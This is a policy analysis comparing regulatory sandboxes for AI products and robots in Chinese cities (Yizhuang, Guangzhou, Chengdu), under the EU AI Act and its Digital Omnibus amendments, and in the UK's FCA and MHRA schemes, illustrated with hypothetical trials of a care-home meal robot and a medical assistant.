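Yizhuang, also called E-Town, is home to the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area. Huang Hai, an official in the area's approvals bureau, told People's Daily that the existing rules on performances mostly assumed human performers. Companies with dancing robots did not know how to comply, and officials had no standard to judge them by.

The district responded with a general plan for sandbox approval and, as 新京报 reported, a detailed scheme for commercial performances by robots and digital humans. It can add more schemes under the general plan. According to 北京日报, any business in a new industry can apply, but only for approvals within the district's own powers. The medical assistant would therefore not qualify in Yizhuang, because the ban on automatic prescriptions is national.

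A company must pass the district's general entry tests and the content review, prove the performer's identity, and show that its staff can control the venue. Huang said officials also consider whether the company has a long-term development plan. Such a plan has little to do with the audience's safety, and considering it could favour companies the district hopes to keep.

The first participant, Yuri, a virtual idol with more than a million followers, joined on 11 June. The district gave her owner a certificate of entry and a "digital artist card". Three robot companies followed on 20 August. One entered a humanoid that dances and interacts with the audience, another a band of four robots that play real instruments, and the third a robot that performs formation dances. The district reports seven robots, 14 full-time safety officers and 16 remote cameras. The cameras are enough to watch 16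 shows at once, more than seven robots can fill, so the district evidently expects more companies to join.

Officials continue to supervise a company after it enters the sandbox. The company reports each show separately to the monitoring platform, and officials review the plan and the content. During the show they can see the robot's location, live video and operating data. Reporting every show is manageable for concerts but would be unworkable for a shop robot that works every day, so the district will need a different system if it extends the sandbox to commercial services, as it intends.

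The sandbox still gives companies real relief. 华 reported that the new rules let officials treat robots and digital humans as cast members, so their owners can lawfully put on paid shows. 北京青年报 explained that the certificate is not a formal licence. The district does not seem to have publicised a standard length for the trial. A representative of Shouxing Technology (首形科技), one of the three robot companies, said that entering the sandbox did not lower requirements and that the company had to take on fuller responsibility for safety. The representative added that the company was now willing to spend more on new shows because it knew the rules.

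No participant appears to have received a performance licence by early November. On 4 November, 人民日报 described companies still performing under their sandbox certificates, but gave no figures for shows, faults or accidents. The companies' comments were all favourable, though they still need a licence from the same officials. Yizhuang has more than 300 companies in robotics and smart manufacturing, and the sandbox has admitted three of its robot makers and one owner of a virtual idol. The district has shown that it can admit and monitor a few performers, but not yet that it can turn the results into a standard for everyone else.

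### One-person companies in Guangzhou

Guangzhou's sandbox requires no application. It is for one-person companies, in which a single founder uses AI to do work that once needed a team. Guangdong, the surrounding province, has tried to attract such companies since March, when it published a three-year plan for them. Newsgd's *Guangdong rolls out action plan to speed up development for AI-powered OPCs* describes the plan.

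According to Yang, a company usually stays in the Guangzhou sandbox for a year. Officials do not fine it for a first violation, and they visit its premises only after a complaint, to follow up a lead about a violation, or during a special inspection campaign. Apart from the special campaigns, this is close to trigger-based supervision.

Suppose a founder's service writes product descriptions for online shops, and one description says that a face cream cures eczema. A rival complains, so officials may visit. They order the founder to correct the text but impose no fine. Without a complaint, the claim could have stayed online all year.

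The arrangement requires very little from the founder or the city, but the city also learns very little from it. The founder does not have to write a trial plan, limit customer numbers or measure anything, so the arrangement is closer to a year of lenient inspection than to a product trial. The leniency is only partly new, because the Administrative Penalty Law already allows such waivers for minor first violations, but Guangzhou makes the waiver predictable.

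The inspection relief also overlaps with a wider city programme. 卢 (2026), in *广州推行“无事不扰”双清单管理机制，已有45656户经营主体纳入“白名单”*, reported that Guangzhou had listed 761 low-risk matters that officials would normally check remotely, and had put 45,656 businesses with good records on a list for fewer visits. Those businesses are not sandbox participants, so the figure does not measure the sandbox's size. The business list requires a complete compliance record, which a new company cannot have, so the sandbox probably helps new companies most.

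When the year ends, normal inspections presumably resume. There is no reported exit test, and the terms don't give the company any licence it lacked when it entered.

Automatic entry also depends on a clear definition of a one-person company, and cities define it differently. A voluntary standard in Zhejiang province, in force since August, requires one person to control the company, generally with no more than ten employees. 吕 (2026) reported in *一人公司 一人主导 全国首个“人工智能OPC”团体标准落地浙江* that the drafters did not limit the definition to the legal form of a one-person company because some founders had taken money from investors. Wenzhou, a city in the same province, defines a one-person company as a limited company set up by a single person, according to *温州出台OPC合规指引 护航“超级个体”轻装创业* (李, 2026). A company founded by two friends and controlled by one of them might qualify under the provincial standard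 but not in Wenzhou.

### Chengdu's rule and the local AI laws

Chengdu's scheme is a piece of legislation on promoting the AI industry, which took effect on 1 September 2026. Most of its 36 articles cover research, uses of AI, computing power, data, staff and money. Yang includes Chengdu in the comparison because the legislation also adopts the principle of inclusive and prudent supervision. The principle guides officials' approach, but it does not itself create a sandbox that companies can apply to enter.

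Chengdu's government issued its rule alone, without a vote in the city's congress. An official told 科技日报 that this made the rule easier to write and to correct as the technology changed, and that Chengdu could turn it into a local regulation after two years of practice. Under the Legislation Law, however, a city government that uses a rule to fill in for a local regulation must ask the local congress to legislate if it wants to keep the rule's administrative measures for longer than two years. For any such measures in Chengdu's rule, the deadline would be September 2028.

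Other places have gone to their congresses from the start. 瞭望, a weekly magazine from Xinhua, surveyed their progress on 17 October.

| Place | Measure | Status in mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen and Shanghai | AI industry regulations | Passed in 2022 |
| Hangzhou | Regulation on robots with embodied AI | In force since 1 May 2026 |
| Chengdu | City government rule on AI | In force since 1 September 2026 |
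| Guangzhou | Draft AI regulation | Third reading expected soon |
| Jiangsu province, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen | Draft AI regulations | At first reading, with a second to follow |
| Hangzhou and Guangdong province | Draft AI regulations | Public consultation held, first reading expected soon |

Hangzhou appears twice because its robot law is separate from its general AI draft. *China's first embodied AI robotics regulation takes effect in Hangzhou* (2026) describes the robot law. Public comment on the general draft closed on 27 August.

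Shenzhen and Shanghai passed AI laws before large language models were widely known. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, told 瞭望 that those laws focused on developing the industry. They also sorted AI by risk, requiring an assessment before use for high-risk systems, and disclosure followed by later checks for the rest. The 2026 drafts keep this approach and bring together the national duties on filing, labelling and ethics review.

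The Nanjing and Hangzhou drafts would also allow limited trials of new technologies and business models whose risks are still uncertain. 瞭望 describes this as turning local sandbox practice into law. That would give officials firmer authority to run a trial, and a later mayor could not drop a law as easily as a policy document. But neither city can suspend a national rule. Xiamen, as a special economic zone, has some power to depart from national law, although 瞭望 mentions limited trials only in the Nanjing and Hangzhou drafts.

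The drafts could also add to the differences between places. Nanjing, Suzhou and Wuxi are all in Jiangsu, so a company in any of them may soon have to follow both a provincial AI regulation and a city one. Jiangsu's draft would give people a right to an understandable explanation of certain algorithmic decisions in fields such as health and finance. Hangzhou's would require providers to assess their algorithms for fairness and tell users how they work and where they fail. A company could comply with both drafts, but it would need two procedures and probably two sets of documents.

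### A trial in one place may not count in another

Yang's main complaint is that a model that has passed its trial in one province may have to enter another sandbox in the next. Some places have agreed to recognise each other's results, but Yang considers these one-to-one deals a poor substitute for a national system. Covering every pair of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions this way would take 465 agreements.

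Repeat trials become a burden when a product needs local permission, as machines that work among people often do. Even a human singer's commercial show needs approval from the authorities where it takes place, and a Yizhuang certificate does not guarantee that officials in Chengdu will let a robot on stage. Some AI products avoid this problem. A chatbot that has completed the national filing can serve users in every province, and the founder who writes product descriptions can sell to a shop in Harbin without leaving Guangzhou.

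Suppose a company makes a robot that carries meals to residents' rooms in care homes. Three provinces each require the robot to complete a sandbox trial before a care home may pay for it, and none accepts another's results. The company is small and has only one trial team, so it runs the trials one at a time, starting in January 2027.

| Province | Admission | Trial | Exit review | Total | Cleared at the end of |
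|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 months | 6 months | 1 month | 9 months | September 2027 |
| Second | 3 months | 6 months | 2 months | 11 months | August 2028 |
| Third | 1 month | 6 months | 1 month | 8 months | April 2029 |

The process takes 28 months. If the other two provinces had accepted the first exit, the company could have sold its robot in all three provinces after nine months. If the team costs 200,000 yuan a month, the extra 19 months cost 3.8 million yuan, not counting lost sales.

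A large company could run the three trials at the same time and finish in 11 months, but it would still pay for 28 months of work and need three teams and three sets of robots. Separate sandboxes therefore hurt small companies most, though local governments say these are the companies they want to help.

The delay also undermines the evidence. By early 2029, the company would probably have replaced the robot's software, perhaps several times. The third province would then have to test either an old version that nobody wants to buy or a new one that the first two provinces had not tested.

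Some repeat testing is useful, as with the self-driving car that has to cope with ice in Harbin. The second province might have older care homes with narrow corridors and slow lifts. It could accept the first province's results on braking and battery safety, then spend two months testing the robot in its own buildings and one month on the paperwork. If the third did the same, the company would finish in 15 months, at the end of March 2028, and residents would still get a robot that had been tested in their province's buildings.

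### The proposal for national base rules

Yang proposes three changes: national technical standards, a common set of rules for sandboxes, and recognition of exit certificates throughout the country.

The technical standards would set minimum security requirements and a method for grading risk. Yang's example is a standard from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology for technical sandboxes, the isolated environments in which AI agents run. Following it could keep an agent from reaching a hospital's payment system during a test, but the standard would not help a province judge whether a meal robot might knock over a frail resident.

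The second proposal is more useful. National base rules would cover entry, operation and exit, and each field would add its own details. For the meal robot, the base rules could define an accident and require the company to record every collision and report any software change. The care-home rules could set the number of residents and the robot's maximum speed. Every province would receive the same kind of evidence, even if provinces reached different decisions.

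Under the third proposal, an exit certificate issued in one place would be equally valid everywhere, and a national platform would share information about sandboxes. The platform should include failures, because otherwise a company whose robot had injured somebody in one province could start again in another, where officials did not know about the accident.

Recognition would be risky without the base rules. If all certificates counted equally, companies would go to the city with the easiest exit requirements, and its standard would in effect become the national one. A city that wanted to attract AI companies would have a reason to loosen its requirements further, since many of the people at risk would live elsewhere.

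The existing schemes differ widely in the evidence they could share. Yizhuang could send another city a trial plan, a content review and months of monitoring data, while Guangzhou could send only proof that a company had existed for a year and perhaps that nobody had complained about it. A hospital or theatre in another province could learn something from Yizhuang's records but almost nothing from Guangzhou's.

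A city also cannot order another city to accept its certificates, so legally binding base rules would have to come from the national level. Wang's November promise of mutual recognition is a move in this direction, but recognising an inspection report is a smaller step than letting a robot into every care home in the country. The receiving province would still need the power to suspend the robot after an accident, whatever its certificate allowed.

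### Sectors instead of provinces

The NDRC's sector sandboxes could solve much of the regional problem if ministries ran them. A ministry's rules apply nationwide, so a product that passed a national care-home trial would not need to repeat it in each province. The ministry could also choose test sites in several provinces from the start, including a few old buildings.

But a product that crosses sectors could run into the same trouble. If the meal robot also handed out pills and sold snacks to visitors, the authorities for elderly care, health and retail might each want a nine-month trial. Run one after another, these would take 27 months, only one month less than the three provinces.

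Yizhuang plans to extend its sandbox to robots in industry, commercial services, welfare and public administration, with different approval rules for each field. A humanoid robot that has finished its trial as a dancer might have to enter the sandbox again before it can guide shoppers, even within Yizhuang.

Repeating a trial in a new sector is easier to justify than repeating it in a new province. A robot that drops a tray in one province will probably drop it in the next, but dancing safely on a stage does not show that a robot can give the right tablets to the right person. The second trial should test the new task and reuse the first trial's results for everything else. One regulator could keep the main file and ask the others for their requirements at the start, so that the company runs one trial with three sets of checks.

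The worst outcome would be sandboxes divided by both sector and province, which could happen if cities ran the sector sandboxes themselves. If the sandboxes didn't recognize one another, a product covering three sectors and three provinces could need to enter nine of them separately.

### The case for local variety

Nobody yet knows which kind of sandbox works best, and uniform rules would also make it harder to find out. Yizhuang's close supervision may prevent accidents or mainly produce paperwork. Guangzhou's light approach may help hundreds of founders without putting anyone at risk, or it may let bad products spread until somebody complains. If Beijing had imposed either model nationwide in June, there would be no other model to compare it with.

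Cities also have different problems. Yizhuang has robot makers that could not get approval for a show. Hangzhou has put much of its effort into advice. 中国新闻网 reported on 2 November that the city had issued 68 legal guides for particular industries and business needs. One explains when a brain-computer interface counts as a medical device and when it counts as a consumer product. The city's market regulator has also published a handbook for founders working alone that explains sandbox supervision in plain language (余 and 李, 2026, *杭州发布全国首个市场监管领域“AI+OPC”入市陪伴手册*). A company that only needs to know how its product is classified may get more from a guide than from six months in a sandbox.

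Local laws can also help prepare for a national one. Wen sees the similar provisions in the 2026 drafts as a sign that some agreement already exists. Yang, despite the criticism, credits Beijing and Guangzhou with filling gaps in national rules.

Regulators can learn from the differences between the city sandboxes only if they can compare the results, and neither Yizhuang nor Guangzhou has published enough for that. The two cities could keep their different entry rules and still both report how many companies entered and left, what went wrong, how many customers complained, and how many companies were still trading a year later. Those figures would cost little to collect, and the NDRC will need something like them before it can choose which parts of the local schemes to make national.

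## How the EU's AI sandboxes work

The European Union's 27 member states could each run a different kind of sandbox, which is the Chinese cities' problem on a larger scale. The EU has tried to prevent this by writing common rules before most of the sandboxes open. These are in the AI Act, a 2024 law that grades AI systems by risk. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps diagnose patients. Articles 57 to 63 cover sandboxes, as well as trials on real users and help for small firms.

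### The law and its deadlines

Every member state must have at least one national AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027. A country can set one up jointly with others, or join an existing sandbox if that gives equivalent national coverage. Regions and cities can open more. The original deadline was a year earlier, but the EU postponed it in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. The law firm Lewis Silkin noted in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

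The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the changes to sandboxes and related measures.

| Subject | Original AI Act | After the Digital Omnibus |
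|---|---|---|
| National sandboxes | Running by 2 August 2026 | Running by 2 August 2027 |
| EU-level sandboxes | An optional one for EU institutions | Also an optional one run by the AI Office, the European Commission's AI unit |
| Plan for testing on real users in a sandbox | A separate document | Part of the sandbox plan |
| Testing on real users outside a sandbox | High-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment | Also high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
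| Simplified quality management | Microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff | All small and medium-sized firms |

The AI Office does not have to open its sandbox. The Commission proposed that it operate from 2028, according to the law firm CMS, but the final text sets no date. The sandbox would mainly serve companies that build products on their own general-purpose models, such as a language model developer that also sells a chatbot. Small firms would get priority, though few of them train such models. A start-up that built a medical assistant on another company's model would normally apply to a national sandbox.

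The Act left the detailed procedures to the Commission, which circulated a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), in December 2025. The EU's own data protection authority, the EDPS (2026), commented on it in March 2026. The Commission adopted the final regulation on 10 November 2026, which leaves national authorities less than nine months before the new deadline. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of European law, reproduces the final regulation's preamble.

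### Entry and the sandbox plan

Any company developing an AI system can apply, alone or with a partner such as a hospital that would use the system. The authority must answer within three months. Small firms with an office or branch in the EU get priority and normally pay nothing. The authority can charge larger companies what the service costs, but must tell them the fee before they start.

According to the preamble that Europalov reproduces, authorities should choose companies based on the legal or practical difficulty each one faces, what regulators could learn about the sector, the benefit to the public and how new the system is. A system can count as new if it offers a better way to comply with the law or protect people's rights. A rejected company can appeal, see its file and get reasons for the decision. Authorities can add their own criteria only if they can justify them, which would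 make it harder to favour a company for promising to stay in the district.

An applicant can qualify by being uncertain how to meet a rule, without showing that the rule forbids its product. According to the preamble, authorities should concentrate on such cases. In this respect the EU scheme is closer to Hangzhou's legal guides than to the sandbox that the letting firm needed, where one specific rule was the obstacle.

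The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the objectives, conditions, timetable, methods and requirements. For the medical assistant, the plan might limit the software to one blood pressure drug, name the two hospitals and set the number of missed kidney problems at which the trial must stop. The company's time in the sandbox depends on the project's complexity and scale, and the authority can extend it. A company that departs from the plan can lose its protection from fines.

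### Supervision and exit

During the trial, the authority advises the company on the Act's requirements, helps it identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and checks whether the remedies work. It must bring in the data protection authority if the project uses personal data, and other regulators if the project falls under their responsibilities. At least three sets of officials would therefore be involved in the medical assistant's sandbox.

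The company must reduce any significant risk that is found. If it cannot reduce the risk effectively, the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the testing or remove the company from the sandbox, and must inform the AI Office if it does. The authority also keeps its ordinary powers to correct breaches of the law.

When a company finishes in the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The company can also ask for written proof of what it completed successfully. It can use both documents in its conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on sale. The company sometimes carries out this check itself and sometimes needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to certify products.

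Market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, and notified bodies must take the documents "positively into account" and speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent. But leaving the sandbox does not count as approval or create a legal presumption that the system complies. If the exit report included good records of how the medical assistant performed on patients with failing kidneys, the notified body might not need to repeat those tests, but it would still have to assess the product. By contrast, a successful robot company in Yizhuang is supposed to leave with a performance licence.

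The exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, and the Commission needs the company's consent to read it. But the authority must report every year on its sandbox's results, incidents and lessons, and publish the report or a summary.

### Protection from fines

Under Article 57(12) of the AI Act, a company that keeps to the sandbox plan and the conditions of participation, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, pays no administrative fine for breaking the Act. It remains liable for any damage the trial causes to other people.

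Suppose the authority advises the maker of the medical assistant that a blood test within the past 12 months is recent enough for a renewal. The company follows the advice, and a patient whose kidneys have failed since the last test falls ill. The authority cannot fine the company for following its guidance, even if the guidance was wrong, but the patient can still sue. If the company had enrolled 30 more patients than the plan allowed without telling the authority, it could have faced a fine as well.

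The protection is less useful than it first appears. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, so a company that runs its software only on old records is unlikely to break the Act even outside a sandbox. Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet either. They start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

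For a small firm with a turnover of €10 million, the AI Act caps the fine for breaching most high-risk duties at 3 per cent of turnover, or €300,000. The cap for serious breaches of EU data protection law is much higher, at €20 million or 4 per cent of turnover, whichever is greater. The sandbox can protect a company from these fines too, but only if the data protection authority takes an active part in supervising the system and gives guidance on compliance. That authority's involvement therefore probably matters more to a company with sensitive data than the AI Act's own penalties do.

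The EU's sandboxes protect participants only from fines. A national rule that only doctors may prescribe would still apply, so the AI medical assistant would need a doctor to issue prescriptions.

### Reusing personal data

Article 59 gives participants a more substantial permission, which is to develop, train and test certain systems on personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. For example, a hospital that collected 20,000 patient records for treatment could make them available to improve the medical assistant.

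A company must meet strict conditions to use the data. Its system must serve a substantial public interest in one of five areas: health and public safety, the environment, energy, transport and critical infrastructure, or public services. The company must need the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and be unable to meet them with anonymous or synthetic data. It must keep the data in an isolated environment with restricted access, log how it uses the data, and delete it when the company leaves the sandbox or the retention period ends. The authority also publishes a short summary of the project.

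The company cannot use the data in a way that leads to decisions about the people it describes. It could test whether the assistant would have spotted failing kidneys in the 20,000 records, but it could not use Article 59 to renew those patients' prescriptions. The trial with 500 patients would need another legal basis for using their data. Article 59 probably would not cover the letting software, since drawing up private leases is hard to present as a substantial public interest.

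### Testing in real-world conditions

The AI Act allows companies to test high-risk systems on real people inside or outside a sandbox. Testing outside a sandbox, under Article 60, suits a company that understands its duties and mainly wants to see how the product performs.

| Matter | Inside a sandbox | Outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Admission decision within three months, then an agreed plan | Approval of a test plan, which can be automatic after 30 days without an answer |
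| Length | Whatever suits the project | Six months, with one possible extension of six months |
| Safeguards | Agreed with the authority for each trial | Mostly fixed by the Act |
| Administrative fines | None if the company keeps to the plan and guidance in good faith | No special protection |
| Compensation for harm | The company remains liable | The company remains liable |
| Result | An exit report | The company reports the outcome to the authority |

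Automatic approval applies only where national law permits it, and most companies must also register the test in an EU database. Even so, a company could start testing on users within weeks, while a sandbox applicant might still be waiting to hear whether it has a place. If busy authorities fail to answer, weak plans could be approved, although the authorities can later inspect a test without warning.

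Participants must give informed consent after learning what the test is for, how long it will last and how to have a decision reversed. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their data. Law enforcement systems are exempt from the consent requirement only if seeking consent would make the test impossible. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and, if it cannot fix the cause at once, suspend or end the test.

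The Act also requires that people be able to effectively reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This is easy when software ranks job applicants, since a recruiter can ignore the ranking. It is harder for the medical assistant, because nobody can reverse a renewal once the patient has taken the drug. The version in which a doctor checks each renewal within a day would probably not meet this requirement, so the doctor would have to check before the patient received the drug.

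The Digital Omnibus extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices, but the existing rules on testing those products still apply. A new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world testing of AI in other products, including vehicles, if they first adopt a framework and notify the Commission. The new provisions started on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* (2026). By November, eight years after China's road tests began, the Commission was briefing member states on national frameworks for autonomous vehicles, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

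### Spain's pilot and the other member states

Spain began its pilot before the AI Act was final. A royal decree of November 2023 created a voluntary trial of up to 36 months. In April 2025 the digital ministry selected 12 high-risk systems from fields including employment, biometrics, essential services, critical infrastructure and medical diagnostics.

The participants practised meeting the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and technical documentation. Experts advised the companies, which assessed their own compliance. The government had little to waive because the high-risk duties did not yet apply to anyone.

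The Spanish sandbox's main public output was advice for other companies. The experience allowed AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, to publish guidelines in December 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). The 16 guides came out only eight months after the 12 participants were selected, and they let companies elsewhere learn from those participants without entering a sandbox. They are useful because official standards are so late. By October 2026, the EU had published just one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

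The pilot provides much weaker evidence about products. The participants volunteered to rehearse future duties, so they were probably unusually well prepared. The pilot had no comparison group to show whether they reached the market sooner. AESIA wrote the guides before the Digital Omnibus changed the Act, so parts of them may need revision. The decree's 36 months ended in November 2026, and Spain will probably need a new legal basis for the permanent sandbox it must have by August 2027.

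France's data protection authority has run related sandboxes since 2021, including a round on AI in public services, and Denmark opened one for AI and data protection in 2024. Both mainly help projects comply with data protection law, so neither is a full test of the AI Act's system. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, sets out what the new sandboxes should achieve but doesn't show that any company has been admitted.

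There seems to be no reliable count of the AI Act sandboxes operating in late 2026. Uuk reported that member states shared their experience with sandboxes at an AI Board meeting on 18 November, but did not say how many were operating. The Board is where member states' representatives coordinate how the Act is applied. The AI Office must keep a public list of planned and existing sandboxes. Spain remains the clearest example of a government that has taken a group of high-risk systems through the Act's requirements.

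### Criticisms and replies

One criticism is that participants gain little. They write a plan, open their system to officials and perhaps wait three months for a place, but they still have to meet every requirement before they can sell it. For a company that already knows how to comply, real-world testing outside the sandbox is quicker.

Defenders can reply that the scheme is for companies that do not know how to comply. A small developer may be unable to tell whether its software is high-risk, and could have to rebuild the product if it gets this wrong. Free advice from the authority that enforces the law is valuable to such a developer, as is access to data under Article 59. These benefits are a good reason to call the scheme supervised compliance support, but the scheme does not help a company whose product the law forbids.

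EU countries can offer exemptions in other sandboxes. On 4 December 2026, the member states agreed a recommendation on all kinds of sandboxes, under which a sandbox may include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). Divissenko argued in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) that the Commission's proposal for the recommendation was a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The recommendation is not binding, and a country cannot use it to waive the AI Act. But a health ministry with the necessary national powers could suspend its own prescription rule in one sandbox while the AI authority supervised the same trial in another.

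Uneven capacity among national authorities is a more serious problem. The European Parliamentary Research Service warned in April 2026 that some authorities could receive more resources than others, and that companies might choose less strict sandboxes. It also noted that countries were designing sandboxes and training staff without the Commission's detailed rules.

The EU has since addressed part of this. Countries have an extra year, the detailed rules now exist, and authorities must use common criteria and templates. A small country can share a sandbox instead of hiring its own specialists in medical AI, robotics and recruitment software. However, officials must still judge questions such as whether 50 test patients are enough, so two authorities could use the same template and assess similar systems very differently.

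The new timetable has also made the sandboxes less useful as preparation for the Act. A company that applies on 2 August 2027, the deadline for opening the sandboxes, may have to wait until 2 November for an answer. The high-risk duties for recruitment software and other listed uses begin a month later. The maker of the medical assistant would have more time, but a nine-month trial that started in early November would end just as the duties for medical products began in August 2028.

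Companies may also fear showing their faults to an authority that could later act against them. The EU authority keeps its corrective powers, and the exit report will record poor results as well as good ones. Carmakers might have the same fear about China's vehicle-safety sandbox.

The main response to this fear is the protection from fines, along with confidentiality rules and the company's veto over publishing the exit report. These probably help with minor mistakes, but they help much less with a fault that could hurt somebody. An injured patient could still claim compensation, and the authority would have to make the company deal with the fault, so it would be wrong to promise companies more protection.

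Confidentiality also limits what other companies can learn from a sandbox. The Bundesnetzagentur expects sandboxes to make their lessons available to all AI innovators, but a company can keep its own exit report private. Spain's guides offer a possible compromise, in which the authority publishes general advice without revealing each participant's failures.

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the AI Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and argues that this makes regulation less stable. The moving deadlines lend some support to this view, although they moved because preparation was late, not because of anything regulators had learned in a sandbox. Some rule changes are also useful, because a regulator that never changed a rule after a trial would waste much of the evidence.

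### Comparison with the NDRC's plan

The NDRC's announcement is much less detailed than the EU's enacted rules, so those rules can only be compared with Wang's general commitments.

| Matter | EU AI sandboxes | NDRC's plan as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The AI Act and the Commission's November 2026 regulation | None identified |
| Division | At least one national sandbox, with sector sandboxes optional | Separate sandboxes for different fields |
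| Relief | Advice, protection from fines and limited reuse of personal data | "Room for trial and error", with no form specified |
| Exit | A report that can speed up assessment but is not an approval | No procedure announced |
| Recognition | Participation has the same legal effects throughout the EU | A general promise to recognise the results of supervision |

The EU started with a law that gives companies enforceable rights, such as a decision within three months and an appeal. It has also been slow, as the deadline for national sandboxes is three years after the Act entered into force in August 2024. A Chinese ministry could move faster, but companies would have fewer guarantees about how officials would treat them.

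The two plans partly overlap on sectors. The November regulation allows sector sandboxes, and lets a national sandbox concentrate on a few sectors at a time while its staff gain experience. By default, however, applicants use a single entrance, and the relevant regulators join each project. This would suit a product that crosses sectors, like the meal robot, because its maker would apply once instead of three times.

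China could offer companies more regulatory relief than the EU can. National authorities in the EU cannot suspend the AI Act, whereas a Chinese ministry can often amend the rule that blocks a product. If the NDRC's sandboxes only gave advice and waived fines, they would offer companies roughly what the EU's sandboxes do, but without the EU's written guarantees.

A German authority must take a Spanish exit report into account, but the product still has to pass its conformity assessment. The report can therefore carry the same legal effect in all 27 EU countries at fairly low risk. A Chinese exit certificate that worked as a nationwide licence would replace that later check, so recognition would require more trust and be harder to achieve.

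## How the UK's sandboxes work and what they have achieved

The UK is the closest foreign parallel to the NDRC's plan because it began with sandboxes for individual industries, whereas the EU wrote one set of sandbox rules for all industries. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, admitted the first companies to its sandbox in November 2016. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has run the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices, since April 2024. The government also plans an AI Growth Lab that could change rules in any sector, but the lab needs a new law first.

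| Step | FCA sandbox | AI Airlock | AI Growth Lab (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Applications all year, with five criteria | Small cohorts, each lasting about a year | Applications once the government has legislated for a particular sandbox |
| Trial | A product with a limited number of customers | Tests that companies run on their own devices, with the MHRA's advice | A product in the live market |
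| Relief | Advice, a limited licence, waived FCA rules or a promise of no disciplinary action | Mainly advice | Temporary changes to legislation |
| Exit | A report, then an application for full authorisation | Public case studies and recommendations | An evaluation, and possibly a permanent change in the law |

### The financial sandbox

Suppose a start-up has written an app that moves customers' spare cash every night to whichever savings account pays the most interest, and the start-up needs the FCA's authorisation to offer it. Full authorisation is expensive for a company that doesn't yet know whether its app works, so the start-up applies to the sandbox.

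The FCA's sandbox has five entry criteria. The product must fall within the FCA's remit, be genuinely new, benefit consumers and be ready to test, and the company must need the sandbox's support. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, an applicant has a stronger case for support if its idea doesn't fit existing rules well or if full authorisation would cost too much for a short test, and a weaker one if it has a large compliance team or already has a dedicated supervisor at the FCA. This favours companies that would struggle to get an answer any other way. The FCA's *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports that about 70 per cent of applications come from firms no more than two years old.

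Companies can apply at any time. The FCA used to admit them in cohorts, but it dropped fixed application windows on the recommendation of the Kalifa Review of financial technology, as King reported in *FCA opens up regulatory sandbox*. A panel of senior officials considers the applications that pass an initial check, usually within 8 to 12 weeks. Under the terms in the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, a company whose application does not progress gets no detailed feedback and cannot appeal, whereas an EU sandbox must give reasons and allow an appeal.

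Before accepting a company, the FCA helps it refine its test plan and choose from five tools: an informal steer, individual guidance, restricted authorisation, a waiver, or a "no enforcement action" letter. For the savings app, a restricted authorisation might allow 300 customers with up to £1,000 each. The FCA might waive or modify one of its own rules if that rule made the test too difficult. If neither guidance nor a waiver would work, it could promise in a letter not to take disciplinary action over the test while the test was running.

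The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page lists two limits on this relief: the FCA cannot waive national or international law, and its letter does not reduce what the company owes to consumers. The EU's protection from fines does not reduce that liability either. A single regulator can still give advice, suspend a rule or withhold a penalty.

*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes the early trials. A case officer helped each company design its test and understand the rules, and the company reported regularly to the FCA. After six months, the company submitted a final report and left. It could then apply for permanent authorisation, but finishing the trial did not guarantee approval.

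About two years after the sandbox opened, the consultancy Deloitte and the industry group Innovate Finance surveyed current and former participants, most of whom found authorisation daunting, according to Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?*. In its headline, Finextra also advised applicants to hire a legal and compliance team first, although the scheme prefers companies without one.

### Testing AI in banks

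AI was the most common technology in applications to the FCA's innovation services in 2026, featuring in 37 per cent of them, up from 31 per cent in 2025. The FCA has also set up two services specifically for AI. The Supercharged Sandbox is for companies that are still experimenting, and AI Live Testing is for those ready to use a system in their business, according to the FCA's announcement of the first companies to join Live Testing.

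The Supercharged Sandbox is closer to a technical sandbox. Investment Week's *Anthropic joins forces with FCA on Supercharged Sandbox* (July 2026) reported that the second cohort would get access to Anthropic's Claude platform. This helps small companies try a strong model and gives Anthropic a chance to win customers through a regulator's scheme.

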